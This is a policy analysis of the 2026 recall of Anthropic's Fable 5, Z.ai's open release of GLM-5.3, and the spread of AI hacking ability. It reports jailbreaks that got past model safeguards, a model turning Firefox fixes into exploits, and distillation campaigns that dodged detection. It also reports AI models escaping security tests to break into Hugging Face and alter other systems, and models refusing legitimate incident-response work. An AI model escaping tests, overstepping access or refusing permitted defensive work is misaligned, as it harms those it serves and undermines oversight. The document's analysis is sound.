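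The letter did not specify the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. It found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code.

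Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result but is not the only source for it. R Street, a free-market think tank, quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings and thought the Amazon team had asked the questions ordinary defenders ask. The government's side is harder to reconstruct. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. So officials may have been worried about the model before they heard of the jailbreak.

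Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. On 26 June Commerce let a set of American organisations and their foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5, which had been public for only three days before the order, returned on 1 July after a 19-day absence.

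### Whether an answer is an export

The Commerce Department normally controls exports by publishing lists of goods and technologies that need a licence. It can also privately inform one company that a particular transaction needs one, in what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. These letters let officials act quickly, before they have worked out a general rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. No earlier letter had covered every foreigner.

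Commerce relied on two provisions. A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that a model with these abilities could be useful to such services, but finds no precedent for applying that regulation to people of every nationality, whatever they want the model for. Stanciuc's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that one of the first to object was Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, which sued on 23 June.

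The harder legal question is whether Anthropic exports anything when a model answers a foreigner's question. Under the regulations, sending a controlled item abroad is an export. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's country. But a Fable 5 user receives only the model's answers, and the weights, design and source code stay on the server. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a stretch to treat this as a release of the model.

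Commerce's past advice supports the same conclusion. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if the company transfers no technology or source code. Congress has also been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Commerce does not have that power yet.

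Commerce could reply that access does give away some of the technology, because a foreign company could use distillation, which means asking a model enough questions to train a rival on the answers. The Harvard essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to the source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Even if Commerce won this argument, it would apply much better to a company that sends millions of questions than to a Canadian developer who sends a few hundred.

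Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested a different theory, that an individual answer counts as technology if someone needs its information to make a controlled item. This comes closer to the actual danger, because a working exploit can do harm even if the model that wrote it stays in the United States. But the letter named the models, not any particular kind of answer. Not all experts consider the order unlawful. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the government's legal authority is plausible and the facts are murky.

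The law is clearer about weights. Someone who receives them has the whole working model, and the Harvard essay accepts that this is probably a release of technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic would have needed permission to put a copy of such a model in certain foreign data centres, but the rule would not have stopped a foreigner from sending questions to a server in the United States. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation. Thirteen months later the administration imposed a much broader control on two models by private letter.

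Better training methods keep lowering the computing power that a given ability requires, so a dangerous model may fall below a fixed computing threshold. A rule based on measured abilities would be less likely to miss such a model, but officials would have to test each model to know whether the rule applied. Neither rule can control open weights, because a company cannot keep a file from foreigners once it is public. This is one reason Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) doubt that export controls can stop advanced AI from spreading.

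### What the recall was worth

Within hours of the June order, a product available to hundreds of millions of people had stopped working everywhere. No government could do that to an open-weight model. If the Amazon researchers had found a universal jailbreak, the shutdown might have prevented a great deal of harm while Anthropic trained a new classifier. But a shutdown can't remove an exploit that somebody has already written or disable a stolen copy of the weights.

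The case for a recall depends on how well the filters still work. Hypothetically, if they prevent 90% of the harm that attackers could do with Fable 5 and deprive honest users of 5% of its value, shutting the model down removes the remaining 10% of the harm and 95% of the value, so the shutdown's targetedness ratio is about 0.1. If a jailbreak has defeated the filters completely, the shutdown removes all of the harm, and the ratio is about 1. On Anthropic's evidence, the June jailbreak was much closer to the first case. Since attackers could get the same help from other models, the shutdown may have prevented almost no harm.

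Nationality is also a poor way to tell attackers from defenders. The order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while shutting out a British hospital's security team. In practice everyone lost access, including the Glasswing partners who had moved to Mythos 5 to look for flaws. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, argues that the order hurt cyber defenders, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. A foreign company that has lost a tool overnight has good reason to prefer an open-weight model, which no government can switch off. If many companies respond that way, frequent recalls would make governments less able to cut off access to AI models.

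The order met all three of Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria for an extraordinary intervention. It acted on a harm nobody had yet demonstrated, restricted people who had done nothing wrong, and bypassed normal lawmaking. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that only ten days earlier the White House had chosen a voluntary system for reviewing new models before release.

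### Time bought, and who decides

Anthropic's own restriction has a better record. It kept a model that was among the best at writing exploits from the general public for nine weeks, and the company used that time to build the filters that later let most people use it. Mozilla and other partners fixed many flaws before attackers had the same tool. The benefit is hard to measure, however, because GPT-5.5 was already on sale. On Epoch AI's index, the two models were about four months of progress apart in writing exploits, and the gap may have been smaller in finding flaws. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, estimated in April that open-weight models would take about six months to match the leading models at finding bugs.

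The restriction left out most of the people who defend software. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced tools, but in June only about 200 organisations had been approved. Large companies with good security teams were among the first approved, although a small hospital or a volunteer with an old codebase may need more help. Glasswing helped some of them indirectly, since a repair to Linux protects everyone who installs it.

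It also left Anthropic, a private company, holding details of unrepaired flaws in much of the world's software. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Platformer, called this an underrated part of the story. Anthropic became a more attractive target for thieves, and the public had to trust its judgement about whom to give access to and what to block.

That judgement was not always about misuse. At launch, Anthropic made Fable 5 give weaker help to people building advanced AI systems, and did not tell them. *Behold Mythos!* describes how this angered researchers. Anthropic soon began notifying users but kept the restriction. A company that limits access for safety can use the same controls against its competitors, and outsiders may find it hard to tell its motive.

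The government's discretion raises similar doubts. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought limits on their use in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some observers saw the June order as further punishment, while others thought Anthropic had invited it by describing its own product as so dangerous. The public record does not establish the motive, because Commerce applied no published standard that anyone could compare with the facts. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, the administration also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so it did not single out Anthropic entirely. But it made that request informally too.

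On the night of the order, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. It has since begun drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Each jailbreak would be scored on how much it adds to what other tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored very low on the first measure. Such a scale would have given Commerce a reason to wait, but companies that sell AI models should not be the only ones to set the threshold for a recall.

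In October Anthropic replaced Glasswing with a programme with three levels of access. Security teams can now apply for the level that suits their work instead of waiting for an invitation, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

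## GLM-5.3: two weeks' delay before an open release

On 14 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Meanwhile it would strengthen its safeguards and let selected security partners try the model under controlled conditions. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the weights once they were public. By early September anyone could download them. Anthropic had also started with a small group of partners, but it still holds the weights of Mythos and Fable, so it can still change its decisions about access.

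### Better at hacking than Z.ai expected

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. All of the improvement came from post-training, meaning further training on particular tasks. In *GLM-5.3*, the notes that accompany the weights, Z.ai writes that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as it did more post-training. The company must have expected some improvement, because it had trained the model on hacking tasks to make it better at finding flaws.

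The notes compare GLM-5.3 with two leading American models:

| Test | Ability | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (score) | Finding known flaws | 84.5 | 77.2 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench (score) | Building exploits | 54.4 | 24.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym (tasks solved out of 869, six-hour limit) | Building exploits | 130 | 39 | 247 | 293 |

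By these figures, GLM-5.3 was level with the American models at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them, although its exploit scores were more than double GLM-5.2's two months earlier. Z.ai labels the Fable 5 results "w/ fallback", which suggests that the older model Anthropic's filters fall back to answered some of the tasks. Without the filters, Fable 5 may be further ahead.

Anthropic's own researchers placed GLM-5.3 closer to the leading models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, judged that, like Mythos Preview, it had strong abilities to build complete exploits by itself. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if people fear open models, but not from telling customers that a free model nearly equals its own.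 The security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open model but behind the leading hosted ones.

### What a developer gives up

By publishing the weights, Z.ai permanently gave up monitoring, bans, safeguard updates and recall for copies that run on other people's servers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists these losses for any open release. Anthropic used safeguard updates and recall with Fable 5 in June. Z.ai can still use both on its own servers.

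Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals come with the weights, and they are weak. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

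The download page for GLM-5.3 later showed 410,074 downloads in a month, three fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones. The number of downloaders is probably smaller, since one company can download the file many times. The model has 753 billion weights, too many for an ordinary PC, so many users will rent access from a company that hosts a copy. Such a company could monitor its customers and ban some, which would restore part of the control that Z.ai gave up.

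The two weeks therefore did little for safeguards but were more useful for repairs. Z.ai says its models have found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, and it offered to scan the code of open-source maintainers who asked. Reports differ on how many of the flaws are serious. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) gives 1,097 as medium to high severity, whereas Axios describes more than 1,000 as high or critical. Maintainers whom Anthropic told about a serious flaw took two weeks on average to repair it, so Z.ai's delay was about long enough for one round of repairs, not counting the time users would need to install them.

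### How long hosted models stay ahead

A much longer delay comes from the lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a hosted model and its appearance in an open-weight one. Testers measure it by looking for the hosted model that an open one equals:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the hosted model it matches

In July, AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro on 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws, giving each model five attempts per task. The easiest 18 tasks suit a technical person with little security knowledge, and the hardest eight require at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty. Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February and GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so the lag was a little over four months.

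AISI also ran the models through the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that Mythos Preview had been the first to complete. GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep to a long plan. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence than the results on short tasks because it has only a few such networks. Its similar tests on open models released between January and September 2025 found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

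The open models also cost less to run. One attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, which did not get as far. On short tasks that both models always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. An attacker on a small budget can therefore make many more attempts with an open model than with a hosted one. These figures use the developers' advertised prices. AISI rented the open models from other companies, so its actual costs may have differed.

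AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may slightly understate their abilities. Its results don't cover other areas, such as biology, and they cover only past progress. GLM-5.2 matched models from before April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI does not claim to know how soon open models will repeat those jumps.

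Other estimates are similar. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, but found its overall ability closer to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports a Lyptus Research study that measures hacking tasks by how long they take a human. The length of task that models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models trail by about 5.7 months, so they can handle tasks about half as long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cyber. For general ability, Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months since January, up from three in their organisation's October 2025 analysis.

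| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cyber | Released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | Open models as a group | About 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | General | Best since January 2026 | About 4 months |

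The lag estimates show no clear trend. AISI's estimate shrank while Epoch AI's estimate for general ability grew slightly, and the differences between methods are as large as the changes over time. Hacking ability appears to spread faster than general ability in CAISI's figures, but more slowly in Epoch AI's.

The true gap may be larger than all of these, because developers hold stronger, unreleased models that outsiders can't compare. Tech Jack Solutions attributes this point to Epoch AI. But the extra gap lengthens Toner's adaptation buffer for a hospital or a bank only if the developer shares the unreleased model with people who defend software or warns them about what it can do.

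In April, Alex Stamos forecast that catching up at finding bugs would take about six months, and GLM-5.3 did so on CyberGym in four. Measurements of exploit building differ. According to Anthropic, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview within five months of that model's announcement. Epoch AI's cyber index, which mostly reflects exploit writing, shows a lag of six to seven months. Counted back from August, that puts GLM-5.3 level with the models of January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. Epoch AI had placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, so an open model that followed the old trend with a six-month lag would need about 13 months to reach it.

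Stamos was therefore about right, perhaps a little cautious, for the skill he was discussing. Anyone who also planned on six months for exploits may have had more time, or slightly less. Every estimate in the table is under a year, which matters more than this difference to a defender deciding when to start work.

### When a fix gives away the flaw

Defenders can use the lag to repair software before attackers have an equally good model, as Anthropic's Glasswing partners did. But publishing a repair can help attackers. Firefox is open source, so its developer, Mozilla, makes corrected code public before the new version reaches users. An attacker can compare the old code with the new, work out what was wrong and attack people who still have the old version. Security researchers call the time between publishing a fix and users receiving it the patch gap. Exploiting it used to take a lot of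 time and expertise, or special access to a leading model.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested for Epoch AI whether GLM-5.3 had changed this. They gave it only what was public when each version of Firefox came out, and up to 48 hours to produce an exploit. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The exploits would have let an attacker read files on the computer of anyone who opened a prepared web page in one of those versions. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

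The first attack would cost more than $1,000. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on Firefox, including early tests and a realistic offline environment, or about $17,000 for each version. An attacker could reuse the same set-up for each new version. The published fix was also not enough by itself, because Firefox has several layers of protection. To get through them in the most recent versions, GLM-5.3 needed a second flaw that nobody had made public. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the 27 October version, and this should make such attacks harder. They spent about as much on Google's Chrome browser and failed, though they think a stronger open model or better instructions might succeed.

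None of the companies that supplied GLM-5.3 for the experiment, including Z.ai, refused a request or intervened. Ament and colleagues had described the work as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as a real attacker would. Companies that host open models could do some monitoring, but this evidence suggests they do not do enough to stop such an attack.

Keeping source code secret offers only partial protection. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview turned 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes into working exploits, as well as 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft does not publish. Epoch AI has not tested open models on this task, but it expects the threat to grow as these models improve.

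For any one user, the danger lasts for

period of exposure = wait for the new version + delay before installing it − time to write the exploit

Suppose Mozilla publishes a fix five days before the next version comes out, and a user installs that version three days after its release. If an exploit takes 30 days to write, the user has the fix long before the exploit is ready. If it takes two days, the user is exposed for six. A model that wrote the exploit faster could add at most two more days of exposure, whereas releasing the new version on the day the fix becomes public would remove five. Any further change in exposure therefore depends mostly on how quickly the software maker releases the fix and the user installs it.

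Firefox and Chrome now update every week, and Ament and colleagues say this may not be fast enough. They advise software makers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, to move them more quickly from test versions to the public one, and to avoid publishing several at once that an attacker could combine. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for months after a fix because some users are slow to update (*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026). But a capable model may need only the changed code to work out an attack. A software maker could also spend $1,000 on attacking its own fixes and release the most easily exploited ones sooner.

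This works for a browser that updates itself. A waterworks that takes a year to install a fix is exposed for about a year whether an exploit takes two days or thirty to write, but with an open model many more people can write one. Finding more flaws can even increase the danger to slow-updating operators for a while, because attackers can use each published fix to work out the flaw it repairs.

Patching still has a large advantage over limits on access. Once users have installed a fix, no attacker can exploit the flaw against them, whichever model the attacker has. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla expects AI to help it find and repair flaws so thoroughly that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively". That is plausible for Mozilla, which has a security team and can update its users' software automatically. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open models help attackers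 or defenders more overall.

### The case for open weights

More than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert made this point on 6 October and thinks it weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks does count against the most alarming predictions, but a month is short, and people who run a model on their own machines leave no record with its developer, so investigators may never learn which model an attacker used. In the week that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the security company Dream did report that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

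The best evidence of a benefit comes from July, when OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. To investigate, Hugging Face had to show an AI model the attacker's real commands and exploits. Claude Opus and Fable refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish studying an attack from making one. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, so none of its sensitive data left the company. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the company went through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, a job that would usually take days.

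A hosted model could have done the same job if Anthropic had already approved Hugging Face for unfiltered access. But a company under attack may not have time to apply, and may not want to depend on a competitor's approval. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that having some models open and others restricted combines the worst of both approaches, because attackers can now run long operations out of developers' sight while many defenders can't use the best tools.

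Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that companies can adapt an open model to their own work and run it in a car or a drone without waiting for a distant server, and that a market with only a few closed suppliers would concentrate power. AISI adds that no supplier can alter or discontinue an open model that people rely on, and that some safety research requires the weights. Brookings also argues that open models can be more secure because anyone can examine them. That argument is less convincing for weights than for ordinary code. A programmer can find and correct a mistake by reading the code, but nobody can yet read 753 billion numbers that way, and a correction would not reach the copies already in use.

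Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos, a critic of open release, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Delangue's claim fits a browser maker and Papadatos's objection fits a hospital with old equipment, but the same release affects both.

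### Testing before release

The US government tests some models before release, but not open-weight ones. A June executive order directed national security agencies to create classified tests for models capable of sophisticated cyberattacks. Developers can volunteer a model, and the government then has up to 30 days to test it before wider release. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* reports that in August the White House told developers it would leave open-weight models out of the testing. On the same day, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said the administration wanted the whole world to prefer American open models and any regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. There is no public sign that the voluntary accord President Trump signed with AI companies on 29 September changed this.

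MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that any reason to test hosted models applies to open ones too. During a security test, Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting that version from testing because its weights would be open. His case is stronger because an open release can't be undone, so testing can prevent harm only if it happens before release.

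Opponents say such tests are pointless because anyone can strip out the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy replies that people can remove the safeguards of closed models too, through distillation or fine-tuning. He understates the difference between open and closed models, since he also says that removing an open model's safeguards can take minutes. A better reply is that the government can test an open model with its refusals removed and judge the release on that result.

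MacCarthy would ban a model that fails, and thinks the ban would have some effect because American law applies to Hugging Face and the big cloud companies. It would certainly deter ordinary businesses, and a model as large as GLM-5.3 is difficult to run without rented servers. But a criminal group needs only one copy and a host abroad, and Saxe expects a black market in hosted open models to develop. Unless other countries joined in, the ban would probably hurt honest users more than attackers. MacCarthy accepts that foreign companies and servers are the main gap, and wants the US government to seek an agreement with China, using access to the American market as leverage.

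So far, Washington's threats against Chinese developers have been about distillation. In July officials said they might impose sanctions over what they called the theft of American technology by this method. Uren reports that Beijing was meanwhile considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models, and doubts that the Chinese government will tolerate powerful models with removable safeguards for long. Z.ai still published GLM-5.3 a few weeks later. If Beijing does stop such releases, it could not recall GLM-5.3, but it could lengthen the lag more than any American test would, because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

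## Rebuilding a capability without the original weights

By its own figures, Z.ai matched the best American models at finding software flaws without having their weights. Guarding weights is therefore most useful when an equivalent model is hard to make. Weapons-grade uranium is hard to produce, at least for terrorists, but an AI developer can rebuild a capability by training a new model for a fraction of the original cost, training one on a rival model's answers, or adding back knowledge that the makers of an open-weight model left out.

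### Training the same ability for less

The cost of training a model to a given level falls because chips do more calculations per dollar and because better methods need fewer calculations. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, combine the two in one expression:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h gives the number of calculations a sum of money buys, and f_a gives the performance those calculations produce. Both improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

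Pilz and colleagues describe two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford to reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model each year. Suppose only a company with $100 million to spend can build a model with some new ability. A few years later a mid-sized company can build one, and later a research group can, but by then $100 million buys a much better model. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest spenders will usually discover dangerous capabilities first, and may be able to use their better models to protect everyone else.

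A lead in AI capability protects against misuse only where a better model gives the defender an advantage. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. For a terrorist group that needs one fixed ability, the access effect (more actors gaining a given capability as training becomes more efficient) is what matters.

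Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast the cost falls. They first put 179 models on a single scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then related ability to the computing used in training:

ability = k × ln(training operations) + b

An operation is one calculation, k measures how much extra ability comes from extra computing, and b measures the quality of the training method. Comparisons of models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way gave an average k of 0.168. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a fixed ability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

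At that rate, a capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $17 million after one year, $2.8 million after two and $0.5 million after three, even if chips got no cheaper. The rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues had enough data to estimate k from only three families of models, and these allow anything from no yearly reduction to a fiftyfold one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an earlier estimate of threefold. Ho and colleagues get ninefold if they follow the models with the best training methods instead of the most capable models.

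| Yearly fall in computing needed | Cost after one year | After two years | After three years | Time until the cost is $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | $33 million | $11 million | $3.7 million | 4.2 years |
| Sixfold | $17 million | $2.8 million | $0.5 million | 2.6 years |
| Ninefold | $11 million | $1.2 million | $0.14 million | 2.1 years |

The later columns may be too optimistic for small developers. Ho and colleagues assume that better methods help equally at every scale. But Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many methods help a lot in a huge training run and hardly at all in a small one. If so, further savings would become harder to find as the run needed for a given ability shrinks.

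Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or a little less than twofold a year. The comparison with the sixfold estimate is rough, because Patel and Han used easy tests and studied only the first stage of training. But their largest runs used at most a millionth of the computing of a leading model, and the slow progress at that scale is consistent with Davidson's point.

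### Frontier models below the threshold

Anthropic has since published evidence that methods matter a great deal at the frontier too. OpenAI had suggested that AI companies pace themselves by agreeing on limits to pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's own figures. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had almost the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general ability index. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

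A developer that has a good base model can therefore make it much more capable without repeating the first stage. Z.ai did this when it turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 in two months. Many base models have open weights, so a developer may not need to train its own.

Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. GPT-4, in 2023, was the first model to take more than 10²⁵, so these much better models needed less than ten times as much computing. The AI Diffusion Rule would not have covered them, because its threshold was 10²⁶ operations.

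The Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026) says that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wants regulators to use a training threshold of 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶. But if the computing needed falls sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take fewer than 10²⁵ in about 15 months.

The most capable models may still need more computing. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) started a forum discussion about what these figures mean for international agreements, and one commenter, Vladimir Nesov, noted that "most" leaves room for exceptions. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that an equivalent would take about 10²⁶ with newer methods. These are an outsider's guesses, but if they are right, matching the best model of mid-2026 still requires computing on a scale that few organisations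 have.

### What a cheap training run leaves out

The $0.5 million in the example covers only the computing for one successful training run. It excludes the data, the staff and the earlier experiments, including those that failed. Patel and Han's results suggest that good data is the larger part of the problem, and leading companies do not publish theirs. Training on thousands of chips at once is also difficult engineering.

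Better methods also don't benefit everyone equally. According to Pilz and colleagues, leading companies have largely stopped publishing their techniques, which now spread mainly through job moves, leaks and independent discovery. A newcomer who doesn't know the latest methods will spend more than the sixfold estimate implies.

A terrorist group with half a million dollars is therefore a long way from being able to train such a model. But it doesn't need to if someone else publishes the weights. Suppose each developer able to build a model with a dangerous ability has an independent 5% chance of releasing it openly. The chance that at least one does so is 23% with five such developers and 92% with 50. The access effect makes misuse easier mainly by increasing the number of organisations that have to refrain from releasing their weights, long before terrorists can afford to train a model themselves.

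### Learning from a rival's answers

A developer can reduce the cost further through distillation, which means training its own model on a hosted model's answers. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their data, so the sixfold estimate does not include these savings.

AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model when the competitor forbids it. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024. In February 2026 Google described similar attempts against its Gemini models. In a memo two months later, the White House accused mostly Chinese groups of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*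 (2026).

The most detailed official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory that the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published on 8 September. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies took billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models in millions of exchanges after late 2024. Anthropic separately attributed campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

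The agencies say the companies avoided detection by spreading their questions across cloud providers, resellers that hide who a customer is, and a grey market of proxies known as transfer stations. When a provider blocked one route, software switched to another. Teams of developers also shared premium subscriptions to save money. The companies tried to extract the model's reasoning as well as its final answers, because a model learns more from worked solutions than from answers alone.

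An invented example shows why this is hard to stop. Suppose a company wants ten million answers of 1,000 tokens each. At $20 per million tokens, the ten billion tokens cost $200,000, a small fraction of the $100 million in the earlier example. If the provider limits each account to 1,000 questions a day, 100 accounts can collect all the answers in 100 days. The answers come to about 40 gigabytes of text, or 4% of the size of a one-terabyte file of weights. A hardware limit on outgoing data can keep the weights in the building, but a public service has to let its answers out.

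Limiting who can use a model makes it harder to distill. While only approved partners could use Mythos Preview, a competitor had few ways to question it at length. Once Anthropic offered Fable 5 to everyone, it had to rely on filters to prevent distillation. These filters face the usual misuse-use tradeoff, because a company building a rival model and a company automating its customer service can both send millions of ordinary questions.

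### How much the copies gained

The agencies say that distillation lets these companies develop models much faster and at lower cost, and they call it the core of the companies' strategy. They say DeepSeek used it for the reasoning abilities of its R1 and V3 models, and Alibaba used it to improve its Qwen models. eSecurity Planet lists coding and working as an agent among the other skills involved.

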